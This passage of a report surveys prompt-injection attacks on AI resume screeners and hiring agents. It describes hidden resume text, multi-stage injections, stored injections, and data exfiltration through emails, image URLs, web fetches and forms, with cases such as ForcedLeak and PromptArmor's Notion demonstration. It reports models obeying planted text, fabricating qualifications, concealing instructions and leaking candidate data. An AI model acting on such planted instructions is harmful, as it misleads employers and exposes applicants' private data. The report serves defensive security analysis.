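| GPT OSS 120B, high reasoning | 11.9% | 7.3% | 28.7% | 66.2% |
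| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

False notices about the job worked best in nine of the 12 settings, and in four they succeeded more than 80% of the time. Keywords did worst in ten settings. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning raised their ratings for nearly any added text. In the other ten settings, the average success rate was 61% for false notices, 30% for an invented job, 21% for an order and 12% for keywords. Some of the keyword successes may be due to chance, because the models ran at their default temperature, which usually lets the same prompt produce different answers.

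The comparison between orders and false notices isn't quite fair. The order was a single sentence, while the attack on the job requirements contained about ten notices, some of which also included instructions to rate everyone as a strong match. The repetition may have mattered as much as the lie about the requirements. The models also had clues that a real screener might lack. Most of the hidden text came with its formatting code, and some of it was labeled as hidden. A real applicant wouldn't add such a label, and text extraction usually discards the formatting.

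Position mattered less than content. In the same ten settings, the success rate averaged 24% for text at the end of the profile's "About" section, 32% at the start of that section, 32% at the end of the resume, and 36% in fields such as the applicant's name, job title or location. Mu and colleagues call those fields the most vulnerable position in their results, but in their discussion they say it is the end of the resume. By their figures, the fields were most vulnerable in six of the 12 settings and the end of the resume in four.

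The attacks could also raise the ratings of clearly unsuitable applicants. Three people with experience of hiring for software jobs rated 61 of the pairs. All three agreed on only 20, and they rejected the applicant in 19 of those. The models rejected these 19 applicants 94.7% of the time without an attack, but rated them a potential or strong match 42.2% of the time with one, averaged over all models and attacks. The sample is small, and the two GPT-5 settings with minimal reasoning probably raise the average.

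An applicant's rating can depend as much on which model the employer uses as on an attack. With no attack, the small DeepSeek model rated 80% of 463 pairs as at least a potential match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for only 20%. The two models disagreed about 61% of the applicants, and most of the attacks changed fewer verdicts than that.

### Ten ways to ask for a good score

Akdemir and Levy of Indeed tested a narrower task with more variety in the wording. A model labelled the resume's evidence for each of the employer's requirements from 0 (no evidence) to 4. The researchers inserted one of ten texts, repeated three times, between the work history and the education section. They tested each text with five OpenAI models and 24 versions of the prompt, many of which included defences, for a total of 1,200 runs. Each run covered the same 50 pairs of jobs and applicants, with 485 requirements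 in total.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the share of 0 labels fell by a statistically significant amount. A success rate of 50% means that half of the runs produced a significant drop, not that half of the applicants got better labels. The test was strict, so some runs counted as failures may still have helped a few applicants. If the researchers corrected for all 1,200 runs, the share of 0 labels had to fall by roughly 11 percentage points from a starting level of about a third.

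Attacks succeeded in 52% of runs with gpt-4.1-mini, 49% with gpt-4.1-nano, 21% with o3-mini, 10% with gpt-4.1 and under 1% with o4-mini. These averages include runs with defences, so they are too low for an employer with no defences. When the prompt contained no warning about injection, attacks succeeded in 30% to 54% of runs across the five models, depending on the prompt's layout and output format. With the prompt that left each model most vulnerable, all ten attack texts worked on gpt-4.1-mini, four worked on gpt-4.1 and one worked on o4-mini.

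The most successful text, at 47%, was a story that the chief executive had already chosen the applicant and needed the file to make the hire look merit-based. A fake test of the system reached 39%, a threat to shut the model down 38%, and an imitation of a software override 37%. Appeals to pity ranged from 31% for a struggling single parent to 8% for a charity that would have to close.

A plain order to ignore the instructions, combined with praise for the applicant, succeeded in only 17% of runs. This text most resembles the ones Akdemir and Levy found in real resumes. Applicants who copy popular phrases from the internet are therefore using one of the weaker attacks, and more carefully worded text would probably work better. Like the false notices in the LinkedIn benchmark, the chief executive story claims to come from someone who could really change the hiring rules. Such a claim may be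 easier for a model to reconcile with its task than a bare order to abandon it.

### When applicants compete

Many employers want applicants ranked, so one can rise only if another falls. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Preet Baxi and three colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 rank invented applicants for an IT support job, ten at a time. They altered resumes by adding either a sentence praising the applicant or an order to rank the applicant first whatever the resumes contained. Neither addition mentioned new qualifications. They ran 100 rounds for each setup with a single altered resume, shuffling the resumes each time.

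Baxi and colleagues measured how an altered resume's ranking changed in two pools of ten applicants. In one pool, all ten had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the other, half had ten years and half had five. The table shows the average number of places the altered resume gained and, in brackets, how often it moved up at all.

| Altered resume | Model | Praise | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
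| All applicants alike | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 places (86%) | 4.1 places (85%) |
| All applicants alike | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 places (7%) | 2.4 places (60%) |
| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 places (59%) | 2.0 places (79%) |
| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 places (14%) | 1.0 places (49%) |
| Five years' experience, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 places (41%) | 6.5 places (93%) |
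| Five years' experience, mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 places (7%) | 2.6 places (46%) |

With DeepSeek, one sentence of praise raised a resume by an average of 4.2 places, which is close to the most any text could achieve when the applicants are alike. The average starting rank among ten applicants is 5.5, so a text that always put its owner first would gain 4.5 places on average. Praise nearly guaranteed first place, presumably because the model had little else to tell the resumes apart. GPT-4o-mini seldom responded to praise, but the few resumes that rose must have jumped from near the bottom to near the top. The average gain across all the trials was 0.6 places, which works out to more than eight places for each resume that rose.

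The researchers conclude that injection is less effective on average when applicants differ in quality, and that a weaker applicant can "occasionally" outrank a stronger one. That understates their result for DeepSeek and the order. If the model normally ranks by experience, an applicant with five years starts between sixth and tenth and can rise at most four places without overtaking someone more experienced. The average gain was 6.5 places, so these applicants routinely overtook most or all of those with ten years. Everyone in the pool met the job's minimum requirement, which limits the damage in one respect.

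The advantage shrinks as more applicants use the same trick. If all ten resumes contain the injected text, the average gain must be zero, because one applicant can move up only if another moves down. With DeepSeek, the gains were almost gone when eight of the ten resumes contained it. With GPT-4o-mini, the gains from orders declined in the same way, while praise had little effect however many applicants used it.

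Real applicant pools are far from that point. If about 1% of resumes contain hidden text, nine out of ten pools of this size would have none, and nearly all the others would have one. Applicants who hide text today therefore have the conditions that Baxi and colleagues found most favourable to them. Competition also protects an employer only when the model compares applicants directly. A scorer that rates one resume at a time, like the payroll employer's, could give a high score to every applicant who asks for one.

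### Getting past a similarity search

Some recruiting software doesn't show every resume to the language model. Kutal (2025) attacked such a system in a demonstration for PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for testing the security of AI systems. The software converts each resume and the job description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It then retrieves the resumes whose embeddings are closest to the job description's, and GPT-4o scores them.

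The altered resume contained sentences based on the job advertisement, in a tiny font that matched the background. These sentences brought the resume closer to the job description in the search and then helped it get a high score from GPT-4o. Kutal says full sentences work better than a list of keywords. The post doesn't report the number of trials or a success rate, so it is evidence that the attack can work, but not of how often it does.

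An instruction to hire the applicant would probably have little effect on such a search, because the embedding model only measures how similar two texts are. Invented qualifications can help both in the search and when the LLM evaluates the resume. Hidden lists of skills may therefore make sense for applicants, even though keywords were usually the weakest attack in the LinkedIn benchmark. The LLM read every resume in that test, so being easier to find gave applicants no advantage.

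### A persuasive case for the worst candidate

Success rates don't measure how convincing the model's explanation is, and a recruiter may read that explanation before deciding. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) examined this in two versions of Qwen 3 30B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. Each had to choose among three invented applicants for a data science job in Mannheim, Germany, and write a recommendation letter of about 300 words.

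The best applicant had a doctorate in computational linguistics and research experience. The second had a master's degree in data science. The third, Jonas Becker, had a business degree, "basic" knowledge of the database language SQL, and a part-time job at a supermarket checkout. With clean resumes, both versions chose the applicant with the doctorate.

Wirth then hid an instruction in Becker's resume to select him, play down the other candidates and keep the instruction secret. Both versions followed it. The standard version also made up qualifications, including work with the programming language Python and a move into a technical career. A recruiter could catch these fabrications by checking the resume.

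The reasoning version planned how to make Becker look good, then argued from cultural fit, presenting him, a native German speaker, as the only applicant who could integrate seamlessly in Mannheim. Wirth considers this the more dangerous letter because it relied on a matter of opinion and didn't falsify any data. The other resumes contradict the claim, since the applicant with the doctorate already lived in Mannheim and spoke fluent German, but a recruiter who read only the letter would have no reason to doubt it.

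In a third test, the hidden text contained specific instructions for presenting Becker's weaknesses as strengths. Some of the arguments were absurd, such as presenting his mediocre final grade as a rejection of grade inflation. The standard version of the model used several of the arguments but left out the one about the grade. The reasoning version included it, and also wrote that Becker's basic SQL skills had been "reframed as" efficient data architecture. The phrase "reframed as" revealed the manipulation because it described what the model had been instructed to do.

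Wirth calls this "meta-cognitive leakage" and suggests that the contradictory instructions overloaded the model. It could also be a quirk of how Qwen learned to separate its reasoning from its answer. The study covers one model family and doesn't measure how often either behaviour occurs, so an employer can't assume that absurd instructions will be visible in the model's output.

The larger experiments suggest that reasoning usually makes attacks less successful, but not by a predictable amount. In the benchmark by Mu and colleagues, more reasoning cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 21% for GPT-5 Mini and from 46% to 35% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 30% to 29% for GPT OSS 120B. In Indeed's tests of two reasoning models, o4-mini resisted almost every attack, while o3-mini did worse than gpt-4.1, which does not reason before answering. These results are consistent with Wirth's case,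 because a reasoning model may obey hidden instructions less often and still write a better argument for the wrong person when it does obey them.

### From the laboratory to an employer

Some of the highest success rates reflect how researchers built the test. Barach reports that all 72 altered resumes succeeded against an undefended pipeline, but the screener was a simple program written to follow any instruction it found outside a marked area. That rule guaranteed the 100% result, which therefore isn't evidence about real language models, as Barach largely acknowledges.

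*Can AI Judge You?*, a November 2026 audit that used 210 resumes, 14 jobs and four language models, reports a rate almost as high for real models. Requests in the body of a resume succeeded about 96% of the time when the prompt did not clearly separate the resume from the employer's rules, and less than 6% of the time when it did. The audit also found that an attack could make the model's ratings of individual qualifications, its reasons and its final decision contradict one another. Sometimes the decision itself did not change, so an employer that checked only decisions would miss the contradiction.

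Most of the other experiments used models that were old by the end of 2026, such as GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the gpt-4.1 family. Newer models are not necessarily safer. In the LinkedIn benchmark, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had an average attack success rate of 91%, compared with 39% for GPT-4o mini. In Edelman and colleagues' 2026 experiments, recent models still carried out tasks planted in fetched material. Employers with thousands of resumes to process also have a reason to choose small, cheap models, which were the most vulnerable in the tests at Indeed.

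The biggest gap is between a single model call and a complete product. In most of these tests, the model that gave the verdict read the planted text directly, without a parser that might have dropped some of it. Zhang and colleagues could not check whether hidden text changed real outcomes because their data didn't include hiring decisions, and they chose not to attack live systems so as not to harm applicants. A better rating also may not lead to an interview, since moving from "no match" to "potential match" helps little if a recruiter sees only the top ten names.

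For the payroll employer, the number of applicants who get a better rating from hidden text could depend heavily on the model. For a rough estimate, suppose the parser keeps the hidden text, mostly lists of skills, in the expected four or five resumes per vacancy. If the scorer resisted keywords as well as the ten less vulnerable settings in the LinkedIn benchmark did on average, about one applicant for every two vacancies would get a better rating. If it were as vulnerable as GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, three or four applicants per vacancy would get a better rating.

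## How does an injection in one stage reach the next?

Text planted in a resume can affect a stage that never receives the resume, because earlier stages copy or paraphrase the planted text into their output. This is called second-order injection. For example, the payroll employer's mailer uses a record and a score that two other model calls produced after processing the applicant's text.

*Narrative Privilege Escalation* describes such an attack step by step. The auditors attacked 305.2-applied-cybersecurity, a seven-step hiring agent built as an open-source course project. Student software is weak evidence of how well commercial products resist attack. But the project's developers connected the stages by pasting each model's output into the next model's prompt, a simple method that others could easily copy.

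### One resume, three prompts

The auditors began with the parser. An instruction in their PDF made the model abandon its extraction task and output a record they had written. The record was valid JSON, a standard format that stores data in named fields. They had encoded it in the PDF so that the model would reproduce it exactly rather than reword it.

The auditors now controlled what the later stages received about the applicant. When they gave the applicant a celebrity's name, the verification step found plenty of matching information on the web and marked the profile as verified, without any further injected instruction. It checked whether the record matched a real person, but not whether that person had applied.

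The record also had a free-text field for a past project. The auditors wrote an instruction to the matcher there, formatted as if the applicant's data had ended and new instructions had begun. The matcher returned a score of 100 and a glowing recommendation. Its report also contained an instruction for the mailer, which then wrote an email with a cooking recipe, a summary of the Second World War and a piece of computer code.

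The auditors used the same chain to steal the employer's confidential job offer. The matcher had the offer in its prompt but couldn't send email, while the mailer, which could write to the applicant, received only the match report. The planted text therefore made the matcher copy the offer into its report and the mailer paste it into the reply. The offer included discriminatory hiring criteria that the employer had not disclosed.

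No other applicant's data leaked. The matcher received one applicant's profile at a time, along with the job offers. The agent saved applicants' files, but the audit describes no way for the matcher or the mailer to search them. An attacker could have stolen other applicants' data through this chain only if one of the stages had their records in its prompt or could look them up.

*LLM CV Screener*, a deliberately vulnerable practice app, has that access. Someone logs in as an applicant and submits an application containing an injection. When a recruiter later uses the chatbot, the injection can make it collect all the applicants' names, email addresses and phone numbers and send them out in an image URL. The developers say their sample attack "typically works well", but neither they nor the auditors of 305.2 give a success rate. Both cases therefore show what is possible, but not how often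 it would happen.

### Repairs and a second leak

After the auditors reported the flaws, the developers changed most of the pipeline. They added a classifier, a small model that looks for injections, and rejected PDFs containing certain characters or phrases. They put markers around the resume's text in the parser's prompt and instructed the model to treat everything between them as data. They also gave the parser and the matcher schemas, which fix the names and types of the fields a model can return. The mailer now received only separate fields, such as strengths and weaknesses, instead of the whole match report.

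The auditors write that the matcher could no longer leak job offers because its output format was locked. That seems too confident, because although the schema presumably removed the extra field that had held the offer, a text field for an applicant's strengths could also hold a paragraph of it. The auditors don't report trying this, perhaps because they soon found an easier way to leak offers.

The attack used the polite email asking for the exact text of the job offer. The auditors say the new classifier screened emails, but their account of the attack shows that this one reached the mailer unscreened.

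One of the developers' repairs may have made the second leak easier. To keep the mailer from writing about unrelated things, they had it retrieve the original job offer and check its reply against the offer, which gave the mailer direct access to the confidential text. The auditors had to control three model calls in a row for the first leak, but only one for the second.

The developers responded by running the same classifier on the email before the mailer drafted a reply, and stopping the process if it detected an attack. The auditors later defeated this check too.

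### Valid format, untrusted words

The auditors blame the pipeline's implicit trust in data passed between its stages. A parsed record looks like the employer's own data because the employer's software created it and stored it in the employer's database, but its text is still the applicant's writing or a model's paraphrase of it.

Checking the format of a stage's output doesn't stop an injection from passing through free-text fields. If a schema requires a whole number for years of experience, an applicant can supply a false number but not an instruction. But a summary or job description field accepts any sentence, including an instruction. The payroll employer's parser writes a short summary and its scorer writes a reason for each score, so both can pass an instruction to the next stage in valid JSON.

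Parsing might even make the model more likely to follow an injected instruction. Ye and colleagues found that injected text worked much more often when it resembled text the model treats as trusted. They didn't test parsed resumes, but an instruction inside a parsed record has lost some of the signs that it came from an untrusted source.

Later stages can also inherit false information without an attack. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) tested a pipeline that rewrites a resume for a particular job, then generates interview questions and gives feedback on the answers. With an ordinary prompt, 58 of 60 rewritten resumes contained at least one claim that the original did not support, and the average was almost seven per resume. The pipeline could then base an interview question on an invented certificate.

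Takano also gave each job advertisement a requirement that the applicant did not meet. In 47% of the cases where Takano could measure it, the model added that qualification to the resume before any human review, turning the employer's text into a false claim about the applicant. A parser that only extracts information should invent less than a model asked to improve a resume, so these rates probably overstate the problem for most screening pipelines.

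Takano had a person with a list of each applicant's true qualifications correct the resumes before the next stage used them. The reviewer removed every invented name but only about 55% of the other new claims. Someone checking records in a hiring pipeline would probably notice an instruction to the mailer, but could easily miss a plausible false skill.

### Records that wait

An injection in an application can stay in the database and take effect when a recruiter's question brings up the record, perhaps months later. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves malicious code on a website, for example in a comment, and the code runs in later visitors' browsers.

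Xie and colleagues tested agents with memory, files and tools in simulated shopping, travel and finance settings. An agent first received the attacker's request and could save information from it. The researchers then deleted the conversation, kept the stored data, and gave the agent an innocent request in a new session. Across 486 test cases, each repeated three times, the attack succeeded 41.9% of the time on average. The table averages each model's results across the three settings.

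| Model | Agent saved the planted text | Later session loaded it, if saved | It changed the agent's behaviour, if loaded | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 98% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68% | 89% | 79% | 47% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48% | 96% | 89% | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 83% | 78% | 63% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 72% | 25% | 17% |

The models failed at different points. Llama 3.1 8B saved almost everything but seldom acted on it later, while GLM-5.1 saved less than half but usually acted on what it loaded. GLM-5.1's caution might help less in hiring, because most failures to save were outright refusals, and a parser has less reason to refuse when its job is to save what applicants write. The parser may still drop the planted text when it fills in the fields.

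Planted text always reached the model when the agent had stored it in data that it loaded every session. When the agent had to search for the data, the text reached the model only about half the time. In the payroll example, the mailer always receives the applicant's record, but the assistant receives it only if the record is relevant to the recruiter's question.

Success rates also depended on the attacker's aim. Attempts to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to change its preferences or decision criteria. A stored false qualification would therefore probably work more often than a stored instruction to send out data. But a success rate of roughly one in three is still high for data theft, since an outsider can apply many times.

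### Using the reader's access

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni reported a stored injection in Now Assist, a set of AI agents from the business software company ServiceNow. Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of research on business software, created a user account that could submit support tickets but not read other users' tickets. Costello then submitted a ticket from that account with an instruction in its description.

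Nothing happened until an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent's job was only to read and summarise tickets, but the injected order suggested finding other agents for anything it couldn't do itself. It recruited an agent that manages records, which opened a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket. The attacker could then read them without receiving any email.

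The access controls had blocked the attacker from opening the confidential ticket directly. But Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the task, so the injected order ran with an administrator's permissions. In other tests, Costello got agents to email out the contents of records and to give a user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

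The agents could call on one another because ServiceNow's default settings put agents deployed in the same place on the same team and made each one discoverable to the rest. The attack also depended on agents being able to use their tools without a person's approval. According to The Hacker News (2025), ServiceNow said the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has an interest in publicising the problem.

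A web form can give the same opportunity to someone with no account. The Hacker News (2025) described how researchers at the security company Noma attacked Salesforce's Agentforce by putting instructions in the description field of a public form for potential customers. When an employee later asked the AI agent to process the entry, the agent also followed those instructions and looked up sensitive information about other potential customers.

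Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports a related flaw in Agentforce and another in Microsoft Copilot. Both let text from a form trigger emails containing customer data, and the companies have patched them. An online job application form is similar because anyone can fill it in and an employee with more access reads it.

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on a simulated personnel database. One table was public within the system, and another, open only to privileged users, held employees' Social Security numbers. The researchers planted text in the public table's department-name field. When a privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department someone worked in, the database agent could come across the text and fetch the numbers. It could then get the orchestrator,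 which assigns work to the other agents, to have a third agent email them to the attacker.

All of the five models except Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the numbers in at least one type of attack, even though the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address. Some of the attacks worked without any knowledge of the database's structure. Naik and colleagues don't settle how an attacker would get text into the database, but they suggest it could come from an entry-level employee or from a complaint that software files automatically. In hiring, an attacker could get text in by applying for a job.

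### Text that spreads between agents

The auditors who attacked 305.2 had read its prompts, which let them write a separate instruction for each stage. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied an injection that makes each agent copy it into its output, so it can reach agents the attacker knows little about. The injected text also included a shared note where agents could collect information. To steal data, one agent had to read the infected document, a second had to add private data to the note, and a third had to write code to send the data out.

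An injection's ability to copy itself mattered most when agents saw only part of the earlier messages. In that setup, an injection that didn't copy itself seldom got past two agents. When every agent saw the whole history, copying mattered less, and for data theft with more than three agents it lowered the success rate, probably because it gave each agent more to do. Most hiring pipelines resemble the first setup, because a stage usually receives the previous stage's output and not the full history.

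Lee and Tiwari used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now very old. Their most lasting result may be that the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, resisted better overall, often because it made mistakes carrying out the attack. GPT-4o was better at recognising an injection, but when it fell for one, it copied the text more accurately and followed the instructions more competently.

They also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that produced it. On its own, this lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. A message carrying an injection still comes from the agent named on its label, so the label doesn't reveal the injection. Combining the label with other changes to the prompt worked much better, but only against attacks the researchers had written by hand.

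Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often planted text passes from one agent to another in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Attacks through messages between agents, which filters on user input do not check, succeeded 31% of the time on average. This average is skewed upward because, for each type of attack, Paul and Nandy report only the result for the most vulnerable of three older models.

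Signing the messages cryptographically and recording which agents had contributed to them cut the rate to 2.8%. That is surprisingly low, because a signature proves which agent sent a message, but a tricked parser would sign the applicant's injected instruction just as validly as a real summary. The record of contributors may explain part of the drop, but Paul and Nandy tested the two measures together. Even more surprisingly, checking the same messages for instructions at every agent's boundary left the rate at 31%.

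An injection can also spread beyond the system it first entered. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulations in which each person has a separate assistant and the assistants never communicate directly. One assistant reads an infected document, stores the planted text in its memory and later puts it into a new document, which another person's assistant reads. In the larger simulations, the text reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, and some chains had eight steps. In hiring, such a chain could start when a recruiter's assistant puts the planted text into a shortlist that a hiring manager's assistant then summarises.

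These results depend on a server run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the planted text into the new documents the assistants sent it. Without the server, the assistants paraphrased or shortened the text, and the attack weakened at each step. An employer that blocks connections to unknown servers would keep the assistants from reaching it. But an attack within a hiring pipeline needs far fewer steps. The text in the 305.2 attack had to survive only two handovers, from the parser to the matcher and from the matcher to the mailer.

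## By which routes can candidate data leave the pipeline?

An outsider who plants text in a hiring pipeline still needs a way to get data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions for stealing data by prompt injection: the system has access to private data, it processes text that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data. A hiring pipeline meets the first two by design because it reads what strangers send and keeps records about them. The third condition, outbound communication, is therefore the easiest for an employer to change.

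Whether an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all three conditions, as Willison writes, depends on the model and the wording. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested six models that held a secret value while reading an attacker's web page. The models refused explicit orders to leak the secret. But GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 0% to 100% with the strongest wordings that presented the leak as a routine technical requirement.

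### Conditions met by different stages

Willison had in mind a single agent with many tools, but several stages of a pipeline can meet the conditions jointly, as the matcher and the mailer did in the 305.2 attack. An employer therefore has to ask whether an applicant's text can reach a stage with private data, and whether that data can then reach a stage from which it can leave the pipeline.

In the payroll example, applicants' text reaches every stage. The other two conditions vary.

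| Stage | Private data in reach | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | One applicant's own resume and email | None of its own |
| Scorer | One record and the employer's private scoring criteria | None of its own, but the recruiter's screen may load an image address in its written reason |
| Applicant database | All 400 records, with scores, transcripts and notes | None of its own, but it releases records to the assistant |
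| Recruiter's assistant | All 400 records | Requests for web pages, images and links in its answers, drafts for the mailer |
| Mailer | One applicant's record and score, plus anything in a draft from the assistant | Email to any address |

The recruiter's assistant meets all three conditions by itself. Text planted in one applicant's record could make the assistant look up the other 399 applicants and put their details into a web address.

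Even if the employer stopped the assistant from fetching pages and displaying images, the assistant could still write candidate data into a draft for the mailer. The mailer sends routine replies without approval, so whether anyone saw the draft first would depend on how the software decides which replies are routine.

The scorer is a less obvious risk because it has no tools, but data can still leak through the reasons it writes for the recruiter. If the page showing those reasons displays images, the recruiter's browser will request any image whose address appears in the text, and the request will include any candidate data written into that address. The loss would be small, since the scorer has only the employer's criteria and one applicant's record. A scorer that compared several applicants in one prompt could leak much more.

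### The outbound channels

| Channel | How the outsider gets the data | What the recruiter has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the applicant | Reads the email | Nothing if replies go out automatically, otherwise approve the draft |
| Image | Reads the log of the server named in the image's address | View the answer or document |
| Link | Reads the log of the server named in the link | Click the link |
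| Page fetch or web search | Reads the log of the server that the tool contacts | Nothing, unless the software asks for approval |
| Shared record or calendar entry | Opens the record or invitation | Nothing, unless the software asks for approval |
| Connected service | Opens the form, file or chat that received the data | Nothing, unless the software asks for approval |

These actions are needed after the model has processed the planted text. A recruiter usually also has to use the assistant in some ordinary way first.

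#### Replies

Email is the simplest route because the pipeline already emails applicants. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes an attack by the security company Zenity on a replica of a customer service agent. The consulting firm McKinsey had built the original with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making agents. The agent acted on email from any sender.

One email with planted instructions made the agent send the attacker a file listing account owners. Another made it look up customer records in a connected Salesforce database and send those. Neither attack involved any action by an employee. Sharbat estimates the agent could leak about 100 rows of data per email, so four emails could carry the contact details of all 400 payroll applicants.

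Zenity built the replica and put only about ten rows in its file, so the test doesn't show that McKinsey's own agent leaked anything. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) says security researchers' reports are too often overhyped, but calls this one sobering. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, paid Zenity $8,000 and issued a fix in April 2025, two months after Zenity reported it. Sharbat believes the fix mainly filters out known kinds of injection and expects other wordings to get through.

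Zenity's planted text also had to change the recipient's address. An attacker who applies for a job might not need to, because the reply already goes to the applicant. Restricting the mailer to addresses on file would therefore stop Zenity's version of the attack, but not one by an applicant, whose address would be on file.

#### Images and links

A web address can carry data after the name of the server, and the server normally logs the whole address. If planted text gets a model to write an image address containing an applicant's phone number, the browser sends the number to that server when it tries to load the image, whether or not the image exists. According to Zenity, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this against Microsoft's Bing agent in June 2023. The practice app *LLM CV Screener* has the same weakness.

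*Notion AI*, published in January 2026 by the security company PromptArmor, describes a demonstration with hiring documents. PromptArmor hid instructions in a resume in one-point white text and covered them with a white image. A user then gave the resume to the assistant in Notion, an app for shared documents, and asked it for help updating the notes on the candidate.

The assistant gathered all the text in the employer's hiring tracker, appended it to the URL of an image on the attacker's server, and inserted the image into the tracker. The leaked data included salary expectations, feedback on candidates and diversity hiring goals. Notion scans uploaded files for injections, but PromptArmor did not focus on evading the scan. The demonstration is therefore strong evidence that data can leave by this route, but not of how often a whole attack would succeed.

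PromptArmor reported the flaw on December 24, 2025. HackerOne, which screened such reports for Notion, closed this one as not applicable five days later. Notion fixed the flaw within a day of PromptArmor publishing it.

A link carries data the same way an image does, but only when someone clicks it. The attacker must therefore make the link look worth clicking, perhaps by having the assistant present it as an applicant's portfolio.

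The amount of data limits both routes in practice. At around 60 characters per person, the names, email addresses and phone numbers of 400 applicants would come to about 24,000 characters. The model would have to copy them correctly into one very long web address or divide them among several. An outsider could much more easily extract only the salary expectations of a shortlist.

#### Searches and page fetches

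If an assistant can open web pages, it can send data out without displaying anything to the recruiter. Willison, in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, describes an attack that Abi Raghuram reported just after Notion 3.0 was released. A PDF contained instructions in white text on a white background. Notion's agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, followed them. It read a list of clients, joined their names and revenue figures into one string, put the string into a web address, and sent it out through its search tool. The instructions described the attacker's server as one of the company's own internal systems.

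Researchers at Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg tested this route in a larger experiment, *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025). Their agent had access to web search and an internal company knowledge base. A user asked it to summarise a blog post that contained hidden instructions to find confidential data and send it to the attacker's server. The agent used the same web tool to read the post and send the data, so an employer could not remove the exfiltration route without also removing the feature the user wanted.

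The researchers used PyRIT, Microsoft's testing toolkit, to generate many versions of the planted text. The web address in each version had fields for an identifier and the stolen data, presumably so that the researchers could tell from the server's log which version had worked. A real attacker could do the same by submitting applications with different wordings and seeing which one produced a request.

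An ordinary search query is a weaker channel because it goes to the search company, where the attacker normally can't read it. The greater danger comes from tools that also open web addresses. A request to an unfamiliar website may attract less attention in hiring than elsewhere, since applicants often link to personal sites and portfolios that the assistant has good reason to visit.

#### Shared records and calendar entries

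An outsider who can log in to the employer's software can read some data there without moving it elsewhere. Willison, in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, summarises an attack on Atlassian, which makes software for tracking work and support requests. An outsider filed a support ticket containing an injection. When an employee used an AI tool on the ticket, the tool followed the injected instructions with the employee's access and wrote internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow used the same route.

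Data can also leave through a public record. Willison's essay on the three conditions describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector could read a public request that anyone could have written, open private code, and then propose a public change containing what it found there.

Hiring software often has similar shared spaces. Applicants may be able to log in to a page with messages and their application status. If an assistant schedules interviews, the applicant also receives the calendar invitation, including any notes the assistant puts in its description. The payroll employer's assistant can't post to an applicant page or schedule interviews, but adding a scheduling tool would give it another outbound channel, and few people would think of a calendar as a way to send data out.

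#### Connected services

An attacker can also use a service that the employer already trusts. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that the assistant in Superhuman, an email app, submitted a user's sensitive emails to an attacker's Google Form, where the attacker could read them. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly.

Blocking unfamiliar websites may not close this route, because many companies need Google's services. It may also fail to stop data leaving through shared folders and chat channels that outsiders can join. Each connection an employer adds may give the assistant more data to read, another source of planted text and another place to send data, so a single connection can meet all three of Willison's conditions.

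### ForcedLeak

ForcedLeak is the closest documented parallel to data theft through an online job application. In this attack, Noma targeted Salesforce's Agentforce through the public form for potential customers.

To build the attack, Noma's researchers first asked the agent which colour red and yellow make. Its answer showed them that it would respond to questions unrelated to sales (*ForcedLeak*, Nytro's 2025 repost of Noma's report on a security forum).

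They then checked the form for a field with enough room. The name, company and email fields held only 40 to 80 characters, but the description field held 42,000. Many application forms have a similar box for a cover letter.

The planted text was a numbered list of simple requests, including one for the number of leads in the database and a repeat of the question about colours. These were followed by requests for the leads' email addresses, with spaces encoded for a URL, and for an image whose URL contained the answer.

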